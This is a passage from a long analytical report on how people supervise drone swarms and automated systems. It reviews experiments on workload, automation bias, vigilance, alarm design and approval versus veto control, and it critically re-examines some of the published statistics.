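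The longest overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds on 17 November, when network failures had grounded almost all the physical vehicles and the commander was struggling to send orders to 30 simulated ones. On another occasion, the automatic assignment software was mixing real drones with simulated ones, so a commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger people nearby. The commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software to assign vehicles. Because group command had stopped working, the effort again grew with each drone.

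The trial supports the claim that one highly trained person can complete missions with a large swarm, with overload lasting only minutes at a time. Its two commanders had both helped develop the system, so it can't establish how well an ordinary operator would do. In the interview, Adams calls the results a first step.

The trial also didn't measure whether the commander would catch a wrong targeting decision. The enemies, civilians and explosives were printed tags, similar to QR codes, which the vehicles' cameras read and looked up in a list. Identifying a target therefore didn't require deciding whether a blurred shape was an army truck or a school bus. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that less reliable recognition could add to the workload, and they expected live video to add to it too. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the images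 were poor and the network was slow and unreliable.

### When the swarm changes size

The number of active vehicles in the OFFSET swarm rose and fell as enemies disabled some and others returned for new batteries. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how such changes affect the person watching. Their 34 online participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip, one drone vanished, and the participant had to name its colour and then rate the workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen participants saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that changed by two at a time, and the other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24, with changes of up to 16.

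After the swarm grew slightly, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the swarm had already been that size. After it shrank slightly, they generally rated their workload the same or higher, as if they still felt some of the earlier effort. Small changes in size had little effect on accuracy.

When the number of drones changed by eight or more, the lingering effect on workload faded, but accuracy changed more than it did after smaller changes. It fell after a large increase and rose slightly after a large decrease. Hunt and colleagues suspect that a large change makes people start afresh mentally. They suggest adding drones a few at a time and considering larger reductions when an operator needs relief. If the lingering effect also occurs in real operations, taking two drones away from an overloaded supervisor might bring little immediate relief.

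That condition is very uncertain, because the participants gave no orders and made no decisions about what the drones should do. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect a missing drone, leaving the operator to assign tasks and deal with new problems. They also described their results for small changes as modest and reported averages without significance tests. The experiment measured how well people keep track of many moving objects, which is only part of supervising a swarm.

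### Robot helpers and language models

A person can also command a group through a helper that turns their intention into detailed movements. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026) modelled one on a sheepdog in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*. In virtual reality, 24 participants had 90 seconds to herd as many of 25 simulated animals as they could into a pen. In one condition, they steered the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons to make it circle left or right, drive the flock forward or stop, and the software worked out the movements.

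For the drive command, the software computed where the helper should stand:

P = C − (R + d)u

Here C is the centre of the flock, R is the distance from the centre to the flock's farthest edge, d is a safety margin, and u is the direction from the flock to the pen. This puts the helper just behind the flock, on the side away from the pen. The animals move away from the helper, towards the pen, and the software updates the helper's position as they move.

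Participants herded about 20 animals with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also reported a lower workload with the buttons, 9.7 on a 21-point scale compared with 11.9 for the joystick. Ten of the 24 still preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two, for example so that they could take over when the flock split. The flock always had 25 animals, so the experiment doesn't show whether the commands would work as well with 100.

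Language models could make the interface even simpler by letting the supervisor describe the goal in ordinary words. *CommandSwarm* (2026) converts such commands into behaviour trees, which are branching plans that set what each robot tries next. A program called a parser checks that each plan is valid. It can catch a plan that the robots can't read, but a valid plan can still send them to the wrong street.

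In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) constrain the language model more strictly. They wrote the mission's requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for specifying order, for example that rescuing the injured comes before fighting large fires. The language model breaks each task into steps that follow these rules, and separate software assigns the steps to robots. A person can confirm or correct the plans along the way.

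In a simulated emergency at a chemical plant, one operator used this system to supervise 40 robots for 11 minutes. The system divided 41 tasks into 155 steps. Chen and colleagues describe the human involvement as sparse, but the operator acted on the interface 140 times, or about once every five seconds. When they tested the system on physical robots, three operators supervised eight robots between them.

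They also compared the system with manual planning in 18 volunteers, 15 of whom had no relevant expertise. With the system, non-experts' planning time fell from 101 seconds to 48. The abstract reports a 49% reduction in "physiological stress", but that figure comes from questionnaire ratings of workload. Heart-rate and skin measurements indicated a reduction of only about 11%.

When Chen and colleagues removed the human checks, the plan quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9, and the average number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. Among the volunteers, experts intervened more often than non-experts and got better plans. An easy interface lets more people command a swarm, but they still need the knowledge to recognise a bad plan.

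### What the supervisor no longer sees

Group commands are easier partly because the display leaves out most of what the individual machines are doing. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier research in which summary displays such as heatmaps reduced workload, but operators often still needed to look at individual robots to find out what had gone wrong.

The sheepdog experiment is a small example of what a summary can leave out. A single stray animal could shift the calculated centre of the flock and send the helper to the wrong place, so Yadav and colleagues had the software leave groups of fewer than three out of the calculation. This makes sense for herding, but in a swarm of armed drones, the supervisor might most need to know about the one or two that had wandered off.

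In the OFFSET trial, the display hid less relevant finds, though the commander could bring them back. Hovering over a vehicle showed its battery level, connection and current task. But vehicles regularly lost contact, especially inside buildings, and the data was sometimes out of date. One commander recalled "flying blind" when sending out vehicles whose displayed positions were at least half a minute old.

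On 17 November, some older drones began falling out of the sky in high winds almost as soon as the mission plan started. The display wasn't receiving the vehicles' data then, and the commander couldn't issue new tactics until the connection came back. The commander started recalling the drones about six minutes after launching the plan.

A display can hide the evidence behind a decision even when it works perfectly. Suppose the 20 drones search an area as a group and the supervisor's map shows one enemy truck. The supervisor can't tell from the symbol whether five drones identified the truck from different angles, or one drone misidentified it and the others accepted its report. To find out, the supervisor has to open the individual pictures. Checking all 20 at 20 seconds each would take nearly seven minutes, so the supervisor will probably look at only a few, and may have to rely on the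 same software to suggest which ones.

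## Do supervisors follow wrong machine advice?

A supervisor who has no time to open every picture must take some of the software's conclusions on trust. Acting on a wrong one is called a commission error. In some experiments people followed most of the wrong advice, while in others they followed little of it and often turned down good advice. The differences between these experiments give some idea of which mistake a person supervising many drones would make.

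### A false fire warning

The best-known evidence comes from aviation in the 1990s, when airliners were getting computers that monitored their systems and alerted pilots to faults. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots of these aircraft flew simulated flights during which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight on which the alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, even though the researchers had reminded them during preparation that they could check five other signs of a fire.

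The same pilots knew the right procedure, though they hadn't followed it. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots explaining their decisions were likely to "remember" seeing signs they would have expected but that were not there. This makes mistakes harder to investigate, because a supervisor who approved a wrong strike might sincerely but wrongly report having checked the picture first.

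The fire warning was one event, and every pilot had the alerting system, so it doesn't show what they would have done without a computer. Aviation Today reports a separate study in which 25% of the pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically.

### Six wrong instructions

The psychologist Linda Skitka ran a more controlled experiment with 80 students, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge went into the red. Each student did eight trials of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total.

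Half the students had only the map and the gauges. The other half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid gave six wrong instructions during the session. Students could have caught the errors just by looking at another part of the same screen. On average, the 39 students in this analysis followed 3.92 of the six, or 65%. Nine students followed all six, and only one followed none.

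These students estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its reliability can't explain why they followed it. People can underestimate a machine's overall reliability and still follow its instructions in a particular case.

Overall, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, even though they missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce. The aid is therefore worth having if an error means only a missed button press, but not if it means an attack on a school bus.

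### Why people follow a wrong machine

According to Aviation Today, Skitka and her colleagues suggested several reasons why people follow wrong advice from a computer. Following the computer takes less effort than checking it. People may also treat it as an authority that knows more than they do. They may feel less responsible for a task they share with a machine, just as people often put in less effort in a group than alone.

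Skitka tested what happens when checking takes no effort. She gave 70 students a written description of an emergency in a twin-engine aircraft. The computer indicated a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed the second was failing. The students decided which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem. Each version gave the reliability of the computer and the gauges and the distance to the nearest airport.

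Each choice scored +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students had no overall preference. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant, with 69 and 61 students, also produced no overall preference for the computer.

Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they hadn't looked at the gauges. If they had looked and dismissed what they saw, the students reading the scenarios should have dismissed the gauges too. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people defer to computers as authorities, because students answering written questions don't hear an alarm as a pilot would, and the alarm may be part of what gives the computer its authority.

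The evidence on effort is mixed. Students with and without the aid rated the simulator task as equally difficult and reported working equally hard. Those with the aid were no better with the joystick either. If they saved effort by not checking the gauges, it didn't show in their ratings or their joystick performance.

A better explanation may be that the joystick competed with the gauges for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. For a supervisor of 20 drones, the other 19 would compete for attention with the one on the screen.

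Commission errors correlated most strongly with shared responsibility. In the simulator experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility had followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered that question after the session, so they may have been describing what they had done.

Skitka's next experiment examined responsibility more directly by adding a second person. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the others formed 48 pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems. Pairs and individuals made similar numbers of errors, although a second person could have caught errors the first one missed or made both less careful. Participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions on average.

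Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in a journal article that teams followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. A second operator is therefore not automatically an independent check, especially if both operators see the same recommendation.

Telling participants that they must verify every instruction didn't significantly reduce commission errors (following wrong instructions), and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching participants about automation bias and the errors it causes did help, but they still followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 for participants with the usual training.

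Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on the airline pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and less likely to make errors. But the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

Skitka's scenarios also suggested another cause, a preference for acting over doing nothing. In the nuclear scenario, students tended to follow the computer when it recommended shutting down the reactor (an average score of 0.36). When the gauges indicated a shutdown but the computer didn't, they tended to follow the gauges (−0.38). The preference was stronger when failing to shut down could release harmful radiation.

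In the car scenario, students preferred to stop and turn off the engine in a safe neighbourhood but had no such preference in a dangerous one. Some of the errors in the simulator, where the aid always recommended an action, may therefore have come from an urge to act.

### Choosing targets with imperfect software

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) asked 18 participants to decide which targets to engage, with different kinds of help from software. One kind only organised the information. The others also supported the decision, to varying degrees.

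Participants made decisions faster with reliable software than without it. The researchers also tested two versions that made mistakes, one more reliable than the other. The more reliable version's mistakes reduced participants' accuracy more when it was helping with the decision than when it was only organising the information. With the less reliable version, both kinds of help caused problems.

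This fits Skitka's explanation. People who make the decision themselves have to work through the information and may notice that part of it is wrong, whereas people who receive a recommendation can skip that step. The researchers advised that designers who couldn't guarantee fully reliable recommendations should give people information instead, or let them inspect the raw data.

### Cadets, civilians and aircraft

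The experiments with students and pilots don't show whether soldiers would make the same mistakes with modern AI. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

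Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice trials with feedback, then ten trials in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and the picture was partly obscured. The experiment followed these steps:

1. The participant identified the aircraft.
2. A supposed team member, described as either an AI or a human analyst, usually offered its own identification. The description said that it had undergone extensive testing and training, or that this was still in progress.
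3. The participant saw a reminder of the first answer and could keep or change it.

The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. They measured mistakes using only AI advice in the five easier trials, because participants could still work out the correct answer from the picture. Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians.

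Those percentages understate how often participants followed wrong advice, because they count all the easier trials with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. In a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The model also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

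The reported rates for rejecting correct advice are much higher, at 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. But the way they counted rejections makes this difference look far larger than it probably was.

The researchers counted cadets as following advice only if they switched to the answer the AI recommended, so a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft and kept that answer after the AI agreed didn't count. The paper says the researchers selected trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and four-ninths of the conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of the easier trials should have included advice. The paper reports 516, so its total must include trials in which the AI agreed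 with the cadet.

A rough reconstruction shows how much this matters. Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice. If their first answers in the easier trials were about as accurate, 100 trials with AI advice would look like this:

| | Cadet's first answer is right | Cadet's first answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 38 trials: they agree | 12 trials: the AI could correct a mistake |
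| AI is wrong | 38 trials: the AI could mislead the cadet | 12 trials: they agree on the wrong answer |

The researchers counted about 44 rejections of correct advice per 100 trials, but in about 38 of these the cadet had nothing to reject. That leaves about 6 real rejections, out of 12 chances to correct a mistake. Cadets followed wrong advice about 4 times per 100 trials, out of 38 chances to be misled. If only real rejections count, the gap between the two mistakes shrinks from about 44 versus 4 to about 6 versus 4.

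The civilians were right only 52% of the time in practice. The same calculation gives about 19 real rejections out of 24 chances, so the difference between the two groups may have been much larger than the gap between 44.4% and 45.1%. These estimates depend heavily on how accurate the first answers were. If cadets were right 85% of the time, for example, they would have only about 2 real rejections per 100 trials. We can't tell from the published rates whether cadets and civilians were equally averse to good advice.

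Even a real rejection of a machine's advice doesn't necessarily show distrust of algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may have kept their first answer because they were confident in it. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases when the adviser was an AI and 6.1% when it was a human. For civilians, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so much of what looks like a response to machines may be a response to advice in general.

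The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians is more secure than any explanation for it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have helped. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while the description made little difference to civilians. Cadets were also more sceptical that AI is more accurate than humans.

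However, the groups differed in other ways. The civilians did the experiment in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets volunteered through a course that offered a little extra credit, and 72% were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The civilians' practice scores were also barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively.

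In the earlier survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias varied with people's experience of AI. They compared the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge tend to be overconfident. On this view, the cadets had enough experience to be past the most vulnerable stage. But in the 2026 model, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Being at West Point did predict this, but that could reflect many things besides AI training.

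### Aversion among Israeli personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a more realistic system, a close replica of AI software used in military targeting. Two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel tested how it affected combat decisions. The main result, which Schneier (2026) highlighted in *AI for Military Support*, was strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

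This is good evidence against assuming that military personnel will approve whatever a targeting system proposes, because the participants came from a military, the software resembled a real system, and the sample was much larger than in the cockpit experiments.

It is harder to say when rejecting a recommendation was a mistake. An AI might correctly identify an enemy fighter in a building, but the person deciding on the strike must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is acceptable, and people can disagree about that even when they agree about who is in the building. Explanations that make people more willing to approve a strike are an improvement only if the strike should go ahead.

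### Why the results differ

The rates of following wrong advice are so far apart that differences between the people alone are unlikely to explain them:

| Participants | What they were doing | Wrong advice they followed |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | Flying a simulated airliner | Virtually all followed one false fire warning |
| Students with a computer aid | Handling 100 events while using a joystick | 65% |
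| Civilians | Identifying ten aircraft | 18.2% |
| West Point cadets | Identifying ten aircraft | 8.3% |

The most important difference may be when people received the advice. In the cockpit experiments, the computer reported a problem before people had formed an opinion, and they could act without looking any further. In the West Point experiment, participants had already studied the aircraft and committed to an answer, so following wrong advice meant abandoning their own judgement. The West Point experiment therefore measured how often advice changed people's minds, while the cockpit experiments also measured how often people relied on advice instead of looking for evidence.

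A supervisor approving a drone's target usually sees the software's label before or along with the picture, so the task is closer to the cockpit in this respect. The low rates at West Point might hold here if supervisors had to identify each target before seeing the label, but that would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

The cadets and the students also differed in how much else they had to do. Cadets could give each aircraft their full attention for several seconds, and the median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. The students spent more than an hour responding to events while keeping a marker on a target. People were most tempted to follow the aid's instructions when checking them meant looking away from something else.

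Participants also learned about the machine's reliability in different ways. The West Point participants read a description of their adviser, then received advice that was wrong about half the time. Skitka's students could see for themselves that their aid was usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As software improves, it gives wrong advice less often, but people may catch a smaller share of its errors.

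Professional experience doesn't clearly explain the differences in results. The pilots did no better than the students, which suggests that training alone doesn't protect people. However, the pilots had also learned to respond to warnings, and ignoring a fire warning is dangerous. The cadets had no comparable habit of obeying the AI in the aircraft task.

The stakes could make people more or less likely to follow a machine's advice. Skitka's students were more willing to shut down the reactor when inaction could harm the public, and less willing to stop the car when stopping could put them in danger. In both cases they tended to favour the option that seemed less likely to cause harm. The same caution could lead someone to obey a fire alarm and to reject a recommended strike near civilians. Caution doesn't explain what the pilots did very well, because they said afterwards that shutting down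 the engine without more evidence was the riskier choice.

Neither of the 2026 studies tested what happens after hours of mostly correct advice from many platforms. In the 20-drone example, the supervisor makes 120 decisions an hour. If the software is right 95% of the time, it makes six wrong recommendations an hour. A supervisor who followed wrong advice as often as Skitka's students would approve about four of them. At the cadets' rate of 8.3%, the supervisor would approve about one every two hours.

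The supervisor would also receive 114 correct recommendations an hour. Rejecting one in ten would block about 11 correct actions, so a supervisor could catch nearly all the software's errors and still make the overall results worse. Whether catching an error justifies blocking correct actions depends on what the drones are doing. Delaying 11 parcels to stop one unnecessary detour would be excessive, but missing 11 trucks might be acceptable if it prevented an attack on a bus.

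If the software improved to 99% accuracy, the supervisor would see a wrong recommendation about once every 50 minutes, after roughly a hundred correct ones. They would have far fewer errors to catch, but would also have had much more practice at accepting recommendations.

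## Do supervisors notice what the machine misses?

A supervisor can check the label when software mislabels a truck, but when the software misses something, nothing appears on the screen and the supervisor has to find the problem without a prompt. Failing to find it is an omission error, which the students in Skitka's study also made when their computer aid gave no alert.

### Attention over a long watch

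People are bad at watching for rare events, even without automation. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face in small steps, once a second. Occasionally it made a double step, and they had to press a key. The watch lasted two hours, but after half an hour their detection rate had fallen by about 10%, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

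Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in a 2008 review that sustained watching is hard, stressful mental work that wears people out. The more obvious explanation for supervisors' lapses is that the task is too easy, so the mind wanders. It matters which explanation is right, because a bored supervisor needs more to do and an exhausted one needs a break.

Researchers also disagree about how far the decline in vigilance occurs outside the laboratory, and Wohleber (2019) describes two positions in *Vigilance and Automation*. Hancock blamed the decline on typical laboratory displays, which bore people, take away their sense of control and may not resemble real workplaces. Warm and colleagues thought that automation makes the decline more likely however good the display is, because it moves people from controlling something to monitoring it. Military drone missions are often monotonous enough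 to leave operators tired, bored and easily distracted, and Wohleber cites a drone study by Warm's group that found such a decline.

### Complacency when other tasks compete

Supervisors rarely have only one thing to watch. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four half-hour sessions of a simulated flight with three tasks. They kept a marker on target by hand and managed the fuel, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the automation missed. For some people, the automation detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes.

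After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people whose automation varied in reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. It also occurred in the group whose automation was consistently poor, so even a poor machine may make people complacent if its performance doesn't visibly change.

When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the automation's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. They evidently could see the failures but missed them when other tasks drew their attention away. A supervisor of many drones can have both problems on the same shift, since attention can fade in quiet hours and be divided among drones in busy ones.

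*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, traces complacency and automation bias to the same cause. People have limited attention, so they give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling. They check the underlying information less often, or look at it without taking it in. As long as the machine is right, this has no consequences, so checking seems even less necessary. If the machine fails to report a fault, they miss it, and if it gives wrong advice, they follow it. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

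The two kinds of failure can still do different amounts of damage. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues gave people several rounds of perfect advice on a simulated industrial process. Then the advice was wrong for one group and missing for another. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. But people can tell when advice they expect is missing, whereas a supervisor gets no such clue when an alarm stays silent as a drone drifts towards a no-fly zone.

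### Air traffic controllers and a missed conflict

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers, who watch many moving vehicles for a living. They worked in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed system in which pilots would share some of the controllers' decisions. A computer aid helped them detect conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together.

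With a reliable aid, controllers performed better and had a lower workload. In a second experiment the aid was imperfect, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it. This result concerns one conflict, so it provides little evidence about how often controllers would miss others. It does show that the problem isn't confined to students with an hour's training.

An aid can make people worse at catching its failures and still be worth having. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a controller working alone detects 90% of conflicts. With the aid, the controller deals with every conflict it announces but detects only half of those it misses. Together they miss fewer conflicts than the controller alone as long as the aid misses less than 20% of them. If the aid missed 2%, the total missed would fall from 10% to 1%.

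Automation doesn't always delay detection either. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft both by hand and with automation. When flying by hand, they noticed ice buildup slightly sooner, but the difference was only marginally significant. Their detection times for a gradual engine failure did not differ significantly. With only 20 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Each pilot was also responsible for only one aircraft.

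### Four hours with little to do

Drone operators report a lot of boredom, and more automation is likely to leave them with even less to do. To study this, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues ran a four-hour simulation in which one person supervised several uncrewed vehicles (*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, 2013). *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis from the same MIT laboratory, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, though some figures differ slightly.

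Hart tested 39 people and obtained complete data for 30. Participants sat in groups of three in a mock control room, each running a separate mission, and could use their phones and the internet, read magazines and eat snacks. Each participant had four vehicles, which searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. The software planned the vehicles' movements and prompted the participant to review the plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Only four targets appeared, one each hour.

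Hart used video recordings to classify how they spent their time:

| State | What it included | Average share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | Only watching or using the display | 34% |
| Divided | Watching the display while eating, stretching or chatting | 22% |
| Distracted | Paying no attention to the display | 44% |

The share of time participants spent focused fell over the first three hours and then levelled off. They knew they were on camera, and the best performer could win a $250 gift card, so operators on an ordinary shift might be less attentive.

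The mission required operators to work for only 1.9% of the time, but they worked for 11.4%, mostly on searches and replanning that nobody had asked for. Those who intervened more found and destroyed targets faster, but their vehicles were worse at tracking targets because the interventions interrupted the software's tracking. Spare time led to extra adjustments, as it did for the people who had only two robots in the maze experiment.

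The best performers had very different habits. The winner was focused 75% of the time and distracted 12%. The runner-up, whose score was only 1% lower according to Cummings and colleagues, spent much of two hours in a political argument with his back to the screen, but he turned round to check his vehicles about 42 times an hour. When he did, the woman he was arguing with looked at a project on her laptop. She was not among the top performers.

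Hart's eight best performers were distracted 41% of the time overall, hardly less than the average for all participants. Two of the eight were distracted about 70% of the time. Six had military experience, compared with 43% of the whole group, though eight people are too few to show much about whom to recruit.

In Hart's results, people who were focused for longer tended to perform better, though the correlation of 0.37 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some distracted people also did well, apparently because they kept looking back. This supports a weaker claim than the MIT News report that operators "performed better, with a little distraction". Performance also varied widely, with more than a third of the 30 participants destroying every hostile target and five destroying none in four hours.

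Checking every minute or so works only if no problem needs attention sooner. The simulated vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map, so the runner-up lost little by looking away. A real drone flying at 20 metres a second would travel 1.7 kilometres between his checks. Hart's measures included targets, reaction times and answers to questions, but none counted silent software faults.

A follow-up, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), tested alerts meant to draw people's attention back to the display. Each participant did one four-hour session with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts could help people who were distracted for long periods but might not suit those who could stay focused.

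### False alarms and missed alarms

Alerts also change how people behave when there is no alert. Researchers distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alert sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on as normal when none does. A supervisor can have too much of one and too little of the other.

Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, had 68 people monitor simulated drones using a collision warning system that was prone either to misses or to false alarms. In everyday use, a false alarm is hard to ignore but a miss may pass unnoticed, so the researchers made the two errors equally noticeable.

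People complied more with alarms from the system that tended to miss collisions, and relied more on the absence of alarms from the one that tended to give false alarms. Their trust fell by a similar amount for both systems. Asking supervisors how much they trust a system therefore wouldn't reveal whether they had learned to ignore its alarms or to doubt that all was well when it gave none.

Both habits are partly sensible. The supervisor in the 20-drone example deals with 120 situations an hour, or 1,000 in a little over eight hours. Suppose that ten of these are dangerous. A designer can set the alarm to go off at the slightest sign of danger or only when the signs are strong, with results like these (the numbers are again invented):

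| | Sensitive alarm | Cautious alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers it reports | 9 | 7 |
| Dangers it misses | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms | 50 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 15% | 58% |

When the sensitive alarm is silent, there is almost never any danger, but five out of six of its warnings are false. The cautious alarm gives mostly real warnings but misses three times as many dangers.

The sensitive alarm misses only one of the ten dangers, but if its false alarms led the supervisor to ignore one alarm in three, only six dangers would get a response. With the cautious alarm, seven would get a response, provided the supervisor responded every time. A designer who tests the alarm without a supervisor could easily choose the wrong setting, because the sensitive alarm detects more dangers.

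### Why a fleet makes rare failures harder to catch

The less often software fails, the less worthwhile it is for the supervisor to look for the remaining failures. If the software misses something in one picture out of 20, a supervisor who spends 20 seconds on each picture finds a miss for every 400 seconds of checking. If it misses something in one out of 1,000, finding a miss takes more than five and a half hours. Other drones wait while the supervisor checks, and almost every check confirms that the software was right.

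A supervisor who stops checking under these conditions isn't necessarily careless. Alberdi (2009) argues that errors often blamed on complacency may instead come from complex decisions under uncertainty. These decisions depend on the case, the operator's skills and the design of the system. After hours of checks that found nothing, a supervisor might be right to stop checking the software on parcel drones but wrong to stop checking it on armed ones.

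An apparent advantage of adding drones is that the supervisor sees failures more often. Suppose each drone develops a fault the software doesn't report about once every 500 flying hours. A supervisor working eight-hour shifts would see such a fault about once in 60 shifts with one drone, and about once in three with 20. Faults would still be rare, though, and any of the 20 drones could have the next one.

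The supervisor also sees very little of each drone. In the example, decisions take up 400 seconds of every ten minutes, which leaves 200 seconds for everything else. If the supervisor spent all of that time inspecting the fleet, each drone would get one ten-second look every ten minutes. A drone that developed a silent fault would wait five minutes, on average, for anyone to look at it. When a drone requests a decision, the supervisor sees its camera picture but has to judge the target rather than the drone. If the fault stops the drone from requesting decisions, it may look like a drone that needs no help.

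A supervisor who notices something wrong may have only seconds to understand it. A pilot who has been flying one aircraft already knows where it was going and how it has been behaving, but a supervisor who last looked at drone 14 several minutes ago has to work this out while the other 19 keep flying. Cummings told MIT News that dull work makes it difficult to act quickly in the rare moments when a machine needs human input. Attention can lapse even when two pilots are flying a single aircraft. In 2009 the pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight overshot their destination by 150 miles, which Hart attributes to a loss of vigilance and situation awareness.

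Experience helps less than it might, because supervisors normally spend most of their time watching drones that are working properly. A supervisor can work for weeks and meet only a handful of silent faults, perhaps no two of them alike. That is one argument for training people with deliberate failures.

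## Is approval or veto the better check when time is short?

Approval and veto should give much the same results if the supervisor has time to review every proposal properly. They differ when some proposals go unreviewed, which can happen within seconds with 20 drones. A supervisor who looks back at one drone after several minutes may find that it has proposed an action in the meantime. Under approval the drone will still be waiting, but under veto it may already have acted.

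### What happens when nobody answers

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the four-drone experiment more fully than Cummings and Mitchell's later paper, including how the veto worked. Up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired its weapon, a box appeared beside that drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing. The box showed the target and counted down the seconds left to veto.

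*Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) describes a system that used a form of approval. When the software found a better plan for a group of vehicles, a button turned green and a tone sounded. The operator could then compare the new plan with the current one and accept it, reject it or try to change it. If the operator did nothing, the vehicles kept following the last approved plan and could still swap tasks among themselves. Requiring approval therefore doesn't have to stop all work while the operator decides. But weapon launches also needed the operator's approval, and a drone waiting to fire has no earlier approval to act on.

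The schemes also behave differently when a message gets lost:

| | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| What the supervisor sees | A proposal to accept or refuse | An announcement with a countdown |
| The supervisor does nothing | The drone doesn't act | The drone acts when the countdown ends |
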